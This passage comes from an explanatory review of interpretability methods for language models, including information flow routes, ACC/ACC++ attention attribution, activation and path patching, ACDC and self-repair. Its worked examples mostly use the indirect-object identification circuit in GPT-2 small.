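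ALTI multiplies its scores through the layers, whereas information flow routes (IFR) use only the local score. IFR keeps an edge if it supplies a large enough share of the node it feeds into, even if that node contributes little to later ones. Suppose an edge supplies 5% of a node, and that node supplies 5% of the next one. Both edges pass a threshold of 0.04, although the earlier one accounts for only 0.25% of the later node. The threshold can also discard small contributions that add up to a large share. If ten heads each supply 2% of a node, a threshold of 0.03 removes all ten, and with them 20% of the node's content.

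IFR's main advantage is speed. It needs one forward pass and some arithmetic on the stored vectors, which took 5 seconds for 50 IOI examples. Ferrando and Voita compare this with the 8 minutes that ACDC's developers reported for ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time. That makes IFR roughly a hundred times faster, but ACDC is one of the slower forms of patching, and the advantage over gradient approximations is smaller.

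### Large contributions that do not affect the answer

IFR measures how much of a vector each component supplies, which can differ a lot from how much that component affects the answer. Suppose the final residual stream has only two dimensions. The first is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the second raises or lowers both names' logits equally. The stream already holds (1, 1), one head adds (2, 0), and another adds (0, 6), for a total of (3, 7).

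The three proximities are 2, 2 and 6, so the scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The head that scores 0.6 has no effect on the choice between the names. The head that supplies two-thirds of the logit difference scores 0.2, the same as the stream it is added to. A threshold of 0.25 would remove this head and keep the irrelevant one.

The search also starts from a vector rather than a particular token's logit, so IFR, like rollout, gives the same result whichever answer one wants to explain.

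IFR also misses influences on where a head attends, because it treats each attention weight as a fixed number. If IFR includes an S-inhibition head, it is because the head adds a large vector to the residual stream at the "to" token. What matters in IOI is the head's effect on the name movers' queries, and the graph has no edge for that effect.

### The choice of contrast

Subtracting the routes for a contrasting prompt removes many generic heads, as it did for IOI. Ferrando and Voita also tried this on the greater-than task, in which the model should continue a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues had earlier found a circuit for the task by patching in activations from prompts whose starting year ended in 01.

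With the same contrast, the IFR routes hardly changed. The heads that mattered for the original prompts also mattered for the ones ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita argue that this makes sense because the model still has to compare numbers to avoid answering 00. When they used starting years ending in 00, the greater-than heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because its result depends on which contrast the researcher chooses.

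The result does depend on the contrast, but the paper's explanation isn't entirely convincing. A number that follows 00 must also be greater than 00, so the prompts ending in 00 require a comparison too, though a slightly easier one. The experiment also counts against IFR as much as against patching. IFR can find the routes for a single prompt without a contrast, but isolating the task requires subtracting a second set of routes, and the result then depends on that set.

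IFR has a clearer advantage on ordinary text, where no natural contrast exists. Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 web sentences and found that heads that mostly read from the previous token were nearly always the most important in their layers. In the lower layers, some other important heads joined the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. The heads that scored highest on addition problems scored among the lowest on web text.

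They also found an odd pattern at the first full stop in a text. Between the first few layers and the last few, the heads and MLP blocks had almost no effect on the residual stream at that position. For later positions, the full stop acted much like the marker at the beginning of a text, even when it was part of an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". It would have been hard to think of a counterfactual prompt that revealed this. The observations are descriptive, though, and a head with a high score on addition may not be necessary for the model to add numbers.

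### Splitting an attention score

To explain why a head attends where it does, one has to take apart the query-key side. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax is

$$s_{ij} = x_i\, \Omega\, x_j^{\top}, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. Each $x$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so one can divide the score exactly among those components.

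This division is not very informative because nearly every earlier head writes something into the space that a later head reads, as Franco and Crovella (2024) point out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. A list of everything with a nonzero contribution would contain most of the model.

They therefore looked for a better set of directions in which to measure the contributions, and found it in the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$. This standard operation writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

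$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\,(x_i u_k)(v_k^{\top} x_j^{\top}).$$

Here $r$ is the width of the head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the position that attends (the destination) with a direction $v_k$ at the position it attends to (the source), and $\sigma_k$ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. A term is large and positive only if both positions have large components along their respective directions and the two components have the same sign.

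Franco and Crovella hypothesize that when a head attends strongly, only a few of the 64 terms are responsible. They define "noise" as the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and "signal" as the remaining terms. Suppose a score of 7.8 consists of the terms 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.9. The last five add up to −0.2, and adding the 3 would make the sum positive, so the signal is the 5 and the 3. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three.

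Each earlier head then gets two weights, one for the destination token and one for the source token, based on how much it wrote along the remaining directions. Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts this way. The earlier heads that stood out generally included the ones Wang and colleagues had already linked to the later head. Franco and Crovella's graph left out MLP blocks and attention to the first token, and it included a head only when more than half of its attention went to one token.

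### Attention-causal communication

Softmax computes attention weights by comparing the scores of all available tokens, so a component can raise the score of "Mary" without changing the attention weight on "Mary" if it raises every other score by the same amount. Franco and Crovella (2025) account for this in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends from one token to another, their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written in those directions.

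A search over every possible set of directions would never end, so Franco and Crovella again take the candidates from the singular value decomposition. To deal with softmax, they replace it with a linear quantity called relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens:

$$\text{rel}_{ds} = s_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \le d,\ j \ne s} s_{dj}.$$

The destination is the $d$-th token, so it can attend to $d$ tokens, including itself. If token $s$ receives more than an even share of the attention, $1/d$, its relative attention is positive. Relative attention is linear, so it divides exactly among directions and components. ACC chooses the fewest singular directions that add up to the total, then the fewest components that account for the total within those directions.

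Franco and Crovella found that what they call control signals cause heads to attend to attention sinks, which the 2024 method had excluded. In GPT-2 small on IOI, these signals were at the source, in the vector of the token receiving the attention, whereas in Gemma-2 2B they were at the destination. Two models can therefore produce the same attention pattern by different means, and the difference would not show in a matrix of attention weights.

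### ACC++

Relative attention is still only a substitute for the attention weight. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) returns to using the weight itself. Its method, ACC++, searches for a small set of signals whose removal would bring the weight below a threshold.

A candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote in one singular direction. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, comes after 108 heads, 9 MLP blocks and the input embedding. With 64 directions for each component, that gives roughly 7,500 candidates. ACC++ searches them twice, once for signals at the destination and once at the source. In the source search, removing a candidate means removing what that component wrote in that direction at every token the destination can attend to, because attention is divided among all those tokens.

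Each candidate has a row of numbers giving its contribution to the score of each token. Added together, the rows give back the complete list of scores. ACC++ ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient while the scores rise in proportion from zero to their actual values. For candidate $i$ and attended token $s$, the result is

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_{j \le d} C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt.$$

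$C_{ij}$ is the candidate's contribution to the score of token $j$, now including the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight of token $j$ when all scores are scaled to a fraction $t$ of their actual size. The expression in brackets compares the candidate's contribution to token $s$ with its average contribution over all tokens. Relative attention makes a similar comparison but gives all the competing tokens equal weight. ACC++ weights each token by the attention it receives, so a close competitor counts for more than a token that receives little attention.

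To see how the methods differ, suppose a head gives three available tokens scores of (3, 1, 0), which softmax turns into a weight of 0.84 on the first token. Suppose also that three candidates produced these scores.

| Candidate's contribution | To the raw score | To relative attention | Integrated gradients | Weight if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
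| (−0.5, −0.5, −1.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.79 |

The second candidate supplies half of the first token's raw score, but removing it doesn't change the attention weights because it raises all three tokens' scores equally. Someone tracing raw scores would include it, while ACC and ACC++ both correctly ignore it. The third candidate lowers the first token's score but lowers the third token's more, so on balance it raises the first token's attention weight.

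ACC and ACC++ differ in when they stop. ACC has to account for all of the relative attention, which is 2.5 here, so it needs both (2, 0, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5, −1.5). ACC++ removes the highest-ranked candidate, recomputes the softmax, and stops as soon as the weight is below the threshold. If the threshold is between 0.42 and 0.84, it stops after removing (2, 0, 0), and the circuit gets one edge instead of two.

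Relative attention is also less accurate because it weights the competitors equally. With the same scores, a signal that lowers the second token's score by 1 and a signal that lowers the third token's score by 1 each contribute 0.5 to relative attention. But removing the signal that affects the second token would reduce the weight on the first token from 0.84 to 0.71, while removing the one that affects the third would reduce it only to 0.79. ACC can therefore include edges for signals that hardly affect the weight.

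The search in ACC++ is greedy. It computes the ranking once, from the original scores, and does not update it as the competition between tokens changes. The resulting set is usually small but is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

### From one head to a circuit

To go from explaining one attention link to finding a circuit, Franco and colleagues begin with the components that directly affect the logit of the correct answer. They run ACC++ on each attention link among these components, add an edge for every signal it finds, and repeat this for the heads that wrote the signals. The process ends when it reaches the first layer or a component that doesn't depend on attention.

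One of their IOI prompts reads "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Head 9.9, a name mover, attends from the final "to" to "Kelly". ACC++ traces this attention to signals that four earlier heads wrote into the vector for "Kelly" and a matching signal that head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, wrote into the vector for "to". The next step is to find out what made 8.6 attend to "Jack". Wang and colleagues left this kind of question open, and patching whole heads does not easily answer it.

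ACC++ also handles more kinds of attention with the same calculation. Some models add constants to the queries and keys, and many rotate them according to position (rotary encoding). For models with rotary encoding, ACC needed a separate matrix for each relative position. ACC++ moves the constants and rotations into the input vectors, so each head needs only one matrix and one decomposition.

The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. For IOI, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086, which is too many to read, to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the signals use only one singular direction. Size alone is weak evidence of quality, however, because a different threshold would have changed it.

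### How well the circuits match earlier ones

Franco and colleagues compared their circuits with published ones on three tasks: IOI, greater-than, and choosing the pronoun that matches a name. They used the first circuit reported for each task and model as the reference, as Franco and Crovella had done before. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this is the circuit Wang and colleagues found with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal along chosen routes.

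The evaluation compared each recovered circuit with a reference circuit, using precision (the share of the recovered circuit that is in the reference), recall (the share of the reference that was recovered) and F1, which combines the two. ACC++ scored about as well as ACC with far fewer edges. Both scored in the same range as three methods that test or estimate effects on the output: ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates patching with gradients, and edge pruning, which learns which edges the model can do without.

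This is a good result for a method that never tests the output while searching. Franco and colleagues take it to mean that ACC++ recovers circuits similar in structure to those from the patching methods, but the scores don't quite establish that. Suppose the reference contains ten heads. One method finds the first eight and two heads outside the reference, while another finds the last eight and two different heads outside it. Both have a precision and recall of 0.8, but they have only six heads in common.

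The reference circuit is also a questionable standard. It omits the generic heads, so a single-run method loses precision whenever it includes one. In IOI it also contains the backup heads, which matter mainly after an ablation, so a trace of an ordinary run is unlikely to include them.

### Putting signals into words

Franco and colleagues tried to label the signals automatically, because a list of 154 edges, each with a direction in a 768-dimensional space, is not an explanation by itself. For each signal on one side of an attention link, they calculated the direction on the other side to which the head responds most strongly. Together, the two directions identify pairs of tokens in any text. They searched 10,000 texts for the best-matching pairs and gave the top 40 examples to a language model, which wrote a short description.

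A different language model then judged whether each description fitted 20 of the top examples and 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues call a signal interpretable if the judge accepted the top examples significantly more often than the random ones. They tested more than 50,000 signals from GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and the shares that passed were 63%, 50% and 31%.

These percentages can make the descriptions seem better than they are. A description can pass while fitting many of the top examples badly, because it only has to fit them better than it fits random text. Franco and colleagues say that the test separates signal from noise and does not measure how good a description is.

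The signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9, for example, is labeled "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". That fits the IOI prompt, where "Kelly" is the second of two names. But many of the examples behind the label came from program code and technical writing, such as a variable called a2 after one called a1, or a protein called IRS-2 after IRS-1. The label could describe a real abstraction that covers both names and variables, or it could fit the code and only happen to suit the prompt.

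Franco and colleagues used a stronger commercial model to write the labels for the circuits they present in detail, and another model to help reduce each graph to its most important paths. These circuits are easier to follow than those the automatic procedure produces on a typical prompt.

### Attributing attention to learned features

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic approached the same problem in 2025 by dividing attention scores among features. In this work, a feature is a direction that a separately trained network has found to be active in only a small share of contexts, ideally ones that share a recognisable meaning. If the stream at the destination is a sum of features $f_a$ and the stream at the source is a sum of features $g_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

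$$s_{ds} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, \Omega\, g_b^{\top}.$$

A large term might show that a head attends because the destination has a feature for an expected name and the source has a feature for a particular person. Feature attribution uses the same algebra as ACC, since both rely on the score being bilinear, but it divides the stream by what each part seems to mean. ACC++ divides the stream by which component wrote each part and takes its directions from the head's own weights.

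Tracing circuits through features requires a replacement model, trained to reproduce the original model's computation in terms of features. It does so imperfectly, and the remainder goes into error terms that have no meaning. Franco and colleagues add that the features can be unstable and are derived from activations without using the model's weights. However, replacing the MLP blocks lets researchers trace a signal back through them, which ACC++ cannot do.

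### Causing attention and causing the answer

ACC++ can find that an MLP block wrote a signal that attracted a head's attention, but it doesn't trace what made the block write that signal, so the path ends at the block. This is a substantial gap for IOI in GPT-2 small, because the task depends on the MLP blocks.

A less obvious gap in ACC++ is that its edges record only influences on where a head attends, not what the head copies from there through its value vectors. The IOI circuit depends on both. Its S-inhibition heads pass on a position signal that the duplicate-token heads wrote at the second "John", and that signal then redirects the name movers' attention. If a duplicate-token head supplied the signal but did not help attract any head's attention, ACC++ would leave that head out. IFR could follow the signal through the value vectors, but it cannot represent the signal's effect on where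 the name movers attend.

Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. Franco and colleagues set it to $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of available tokens, so a token must receive $k$ times its even share of attention. They plotted all the attention weights in several models and saw a bend in the curve between $k = 1.5$ and $k = 2.5$, which separates nearly even attention from concentrated attention. With fifteen tokens, these values give thresholds of 0.10 and 0.17. They used $k = 2.5$ for English IOI prompts and $k = 1.5$ for a multilingual version, and say they do not know how well the rule works elsewhere.

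ACC++ removes a signal from the calculation of one head's attention and keeps everything else the same. This shows that the signal caused the attention on that run, given the rest of the model. The main limitation of this criterion is that it doesn't show whether the answer would have been different without the signal. Because the backup heads can replace the name movers, a signal could completely determine where head 9.9 attends and still have almost no effect on whether GPT-2 outputs "Mary".

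Tracing an unmodified run could be seen as a strength. Franco and Crovella argue that it avoids the self-repair that complicates patching, and the name movers did do the copying on that run, even if other components would have taken over had they been removed. Whether the name movers belong in the circuit depends on whether a circuit should contain everything the model used or only what it needed.

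Franco and colleagues also tested the output by weakening or strengthening ACC++ signals inside the running model. This changed performance on IOI considerably, while doing the same to random signals had much less effect. The interventions barely changed the direction or length of the residual stream, so the effect probably did not come from pushing the model into an unfamiliar state. At least some signals that cause attention therefore also matter for the answer. Showing this required an intervention, and the result doesn't imply that each of the 154 edges in an average GPT-2 circuit would pass the same test.

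## Activation patching, path patching and automated search

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a form of activation patching that runs the model three times.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in step 1.

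If the third run moves the output back towards the original answer, the component carries information that matters. Zhang and Nanda put the effect on a common scale by dividing it by the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the original behaviour completely. For IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Restoring the original activations of the S-inhibition heads gave an effect of 1.04, so these heads were enough to switch the model back to "Mary".

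### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a counterfactual activation into the original run to see whether the behaviour breaks. They often call this "noising", and call restoring an original activation "denoising", even when neither involves noise.

Wang and colleagues patched in this second direction when they reversed both S-inhibition signals, which changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. Swapping the roles of the two names in the prompts should give a difference of about −3.55, because the prompts are of the same kind but have the opposite answer. The patch therefore covered about 95% of the distance from 3.55 to −3.55, which agrees well with the result from restoring.

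The two directions can give different results. Suppose two inputs, A and B, determine whether a component turns on. Both inputs are on in the original run and off in the counterfactual run. The table shows the results of patching A alone, and patching B alone gives the same results.

| Patch | Both inputs needed (AND) | Either input enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the counterfactual run | stays off | turns on |
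| Corrupt A in the original run | turns off | stays on |

If a component needs two inputs together, restoring them one at a time finds neither, while corrupting them one at a time finds each. If either input is enough, the reverse is true. An induction head needs both inputs because it matches the current token with what a previous-token head wrote earlier in the text. The name movers and their backups are closer to the second case, since either group can copy the name.

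Restoring activations also tends to identify only part of a chain of components. An activation from the original run already includes the effects of every earlier component that fed into it. The S-inhibition heads could restore the answer alone because their stored activations included the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads. So an effect of 1.04 shows that the S-inhibition heads are sufficient at their stage of the computation, but not that the earlier heads are unnecessary.

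### Choosing the replacement

Patching can reveal a component only if it carries information that differs between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from two kinds of prompt. When the position signal differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the repeated name differed but its position did not, it fell by less than 8% as much. These heads evidently carry the position of the repeated name and almost no information about which name it was. Patching from only the second kind of prompt would have made them seem unimportant.

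Zero and mean ablation are forms of activation patching that replace an activation with zeros or an average instead of its value on another prompt. They are useful when no natural counterfactual prompt exists, but they remove much more than one feature.

Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Meng and colleagues introduced this in 2022 as causal tracing, and used it to argue that language models recall facts mainly in early-to-middle MLP blocks, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The effect of restoring the MLP blocks had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with the paired prompts. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

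In the IOI results, the reason seems to be that noise damaged the mechanism itself as well as removing the information about which name was repeated. On ordinary prompts, the name movers give "Mary" 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", that fell to 26%, and the first "John" received 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then had an effect of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when they swapped the name instead. The noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that helps with the task, look harmful.

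Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar tokens wherever possible, because this gives the model the kind of prompt it was trained on. They call their evidence against noise tentative and do not claim that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

The finding about MLP blocks may not hold for every model either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tests this by blocking the output of whole attention and MLP blocks. In Qwen models, early attention layers contributed more than MLP blocks to recalling facts at the last subject token.

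Patching results depend on which tokens one changes, even with the same task and model. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method detected all three.

### Choosing the measure

Zhang and Nanda also compared ways of measuring the output. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across all heads. The table shows how many heads from the main groups of the IOI circuit they detected when they changed the second "John". It omits the backup heads and some duplicate-token and induction heads with less distinct attention patterns.

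| Change to the prompt | Measure | Name mover | Duplicate-token | S-inhibition | Negative name mover | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

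With the swapped name, the probability metric failed to detect head 11.10, one of the negative name movers. The counterfactual run gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, and since probabilities can't be negative, restoring a head could lower this by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection. With three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005, and the metric detected neither negative head. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected both.

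Zhang and Nanda also prefer the logit difference because it ignores heads that raise the logits of all names equally. But in a counterfactual run, where "John" has the higher logit, a patch that only makes the model's predictions less certain can lower the logit for "John" and look like evidence for "Mary". Checking the two logits separately reveals this problem.

All the heads in the table belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so patching produced no obvious false positives here. But even the best of the four combinations detected only 8 of 13 heads. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit took both manual inspection and a more precise form of patching.

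### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input to every later component that reads from it, so the output shows the head's total effect but not the route by which it acted. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver).

1. Run the model on the original and the counterfactual prompt and store the activations of both.
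2. Run the original prompt with the sender's counterfactual activation. Keep every other attention head fixed at its original output, and record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks every path through a third head. The MLPs between the sender and the receiver are not fixed, so a "direct" path in this procedure can run through them.

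The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the final vector that produces the logits. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by using the final vector as the receiver, and found the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers' queries. Ordinary patching could have shown that the S-inhibition heads mattered, but not that they acted by changing where the name movers attend.

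Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A researcher lists the paths that are supposed to produce a behaviour, and every other path receives the counterfactual input. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same. They report how far the hypothesis succeeds as

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the listed paths intact}}{\text{average change in the baseline}}.$$

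They tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer model without MLP blocks. In this account, an induction head's queries and values depend directly on the tokens at the two ends of the attention link, and its keys depend on a previous-token head in the first layer. Testing the baseline claim that the two induction heads do nothing changed the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) by an average of 0.702 per token.

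The claims about values, keys and queries explained 64.1%, 53.3% and 48.7% of the effect when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then noticed that several first-layer heads attend largely to their own position, so the induction heads could also be reading the token through them. Allowing for this raised the figure to 48.6%. Information from before the previous token, which the simple account leaves out, also seemed to matter. The minimal two-head mechanism is therefore real but explains less than half of what these heads do on ordinary text, even in a very small model.

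Precise patching requires many model runs. Patching every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small one at a time takes 156 patched runs for each pair of prompts, and path patching needs a new sweep over the senders for each receiver. By contrast, attribution patching approximates ordinary patching with two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduced the computation needed for path patching by first pruning heads that seemed unimportant. This removed 56% of the search space on average and cut the search's computation by 60% to 93%. Pruning alone could not replace path patching, because at equal performance the circuits from path patching were at least 48% smaller than those from ordinary pruning. Ordinary pruning also tended to discard heads that respond only to the task. *APP* kept more of these heads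 by scoring the difference between activations on the original and counterfactual prompts.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout is the most direct causal test of a link in an attention map. It sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. The model then runs as usual without that link.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied when a model retrieves a fact. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the final position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", and measured the probability of the right answer, "Apple". They tested GPT-J and the largest GPT-2, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

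Blocking access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject second. Rollout could not show this order because it combines all the layers into one table.

A knockout tests only the direct link. If the position of "owned" already contains information about "Beats Music", the final position can still get it from there. The model may therefore use the subject even when the knockout has a small effect, and a small effect doesn't refute a rollout map, which includes the indirect routes.

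Geva and colleagues also blocked several adjacent layers at a time, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J, so their results describe groups of layers. Blocking attention to one position shifts attention to the others, and value zeroing avoids this shift.

### ACDC

Wang and colleagues' version of path patching requires a person to choose each new receiver. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the complete graph of components and edges and works from the output back to the input.

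1. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt.
2. Run the model and compare its output probabilities with those of the full model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
3. If replacing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
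4. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next earlier component.

A removed edge keeps its counterfactual value in all later tests, so each test depends on the earlier ones. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. Conmy and colleagues found a case in which the search order affected their results. Small effects can also add up. If 500 edges each raise the divergence by slightly less than $\tau$, ACDC removes all of them, and the total change approaches $500\tau$.

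ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit. On IOI, every head in one circuit that Conmy and colleagues present also belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit. But the full IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in this representation, so recovering only correct heads is much easier than recovering the whole circuit.

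ACDC's results depended heavily on the settings. Two of the test models were tiny transformers that a compiler had built to carry out a known algorithm, which gives an unusually reliable reference for checking the recovered circuits. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with activations from counterfactual inputs. Counterfactual activations are usually preferred, and Conmy and colleagues don't offer a replacement method that works everywhere. The choice of metric also mattered. For IOI, logit difference gave worse results than KL divergence, while a task-specific measure made a circuit for completing Python documentation easier to recover.

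ACDC also tends to miss components that oppose the right answer. Corrupting a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a search that preserves a high logit difference tends to discard that head. KL divergence counts any change in the output, whether or not it favours the right answer. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds, which also kept many more edges.

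Automated search takes a lot of compute because it tests edges instead of components. It may need roughly one run per edge, which means tens of thousands of runs for GPT-2 small, although each run can process many prompts together. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of components, so the compute required rises quickly with model size.

### Self-repair after ablation

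The backup name movers show that ablating a component can understate its importance, because the rest of the model adapts. Wang and colleagues found that the negative name movers adapted too. After the three name movers were ablated, the negative name movers pushed the output away from "Mary" less, and one of them, 10.7, began to push it towards "Mary".

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model. When an attention layer was ablated, later layers made up for roughly 70% of its contribution. Some of this compensation came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer and did so less after the ablation. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, although it could still play a part in GPT-2 small.

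In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models. They found self-repair across ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which needs no backup component. Suppose the final stream is (4, 3), the first entry is the logit difference, and normalisation scales the vector to length one. The logit difference is then 4/5, or 0.80. If a head wrote (2, 0), removing it leaves (2, 3). With the old scaling the logit difference would fall to 2/5, or 0.40, but normalisation scales the shorter vector up more, giving about 0.55 and making up for more than a third of the loss.

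One way to account for self-repair is to measure the direct effect. Path patching to the logits keeps all the other heads fixed, so the backups cannot compensate and the name movers show a large effect. This measures how much the name movers contributed on that run. The total effect of ablating them measures how much the output depends on them once the backups can compensate, so comparing the two effects gives an estimate of the repair.

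### Effects that appear only together

Self-repair belongs to a larger problem with changing one component at a time. If $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ are the effects of corrupting A and B separately, and $E(A,B)$ is the effect of corrupting both, their interaction is

$$I = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

When either of two inputs is sufficient on its own, each has a separate effect of 0 and their joint effect is 1, so the whole effect is interaction. A list of separate effects would leave out both inputs.

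Mueller sets out the general argument in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). Tests that measure the effect of removing a single component miss causes that have a substitute. Causal effects also don't always carry along a chain. Suppose C turns on whenever B is above zero, and corrupting A lowers B from 2 to 1. Both edges can pass a local test, because corrupting A changes B and ablating B to zero turns off C. But corrupting A doesn't change C, because B stays above zero.

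In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent MLP blocks, then restored the same blocks one at a time and added up the effects. The peak effect from restoring a window together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects, respectively. They suggest that the blocks may compute something together, or that restoring neighbouring blocks keeps corrupted information from passing through the window. In either case, the sharp peak comes from restoring the blocks together, and patching them one at a time gives much weaker evidence that factual recall happens at a particular depth.

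Testing every combination is impractical because GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of components and about 528 million pairs of edges, before counting groups of three or more. Patching in both directions takes less compute, and restoring activations can find substitute components that corrupting them misses. Researchers can also remove a known group of components and search again, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads.

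### The subspace illusion

An activation can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this can change the output through a pathway the model wasn't using. If $v$ is a direction of length one, patching along it turns the activation $x$ into

$$x' = x + \big((x_{\text{cf}} - x)\cdot v\big)\,v,$$

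where $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the activation on the counterfactual prompt.

Suppose the activation has two entries. The first is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the counterfactual prompt, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later components would respond if it changed. Patching the whole activation, or either entry alone, has no effect on the output because the second entry stays at 0. But patching along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which changes the second entry and therefore the output.

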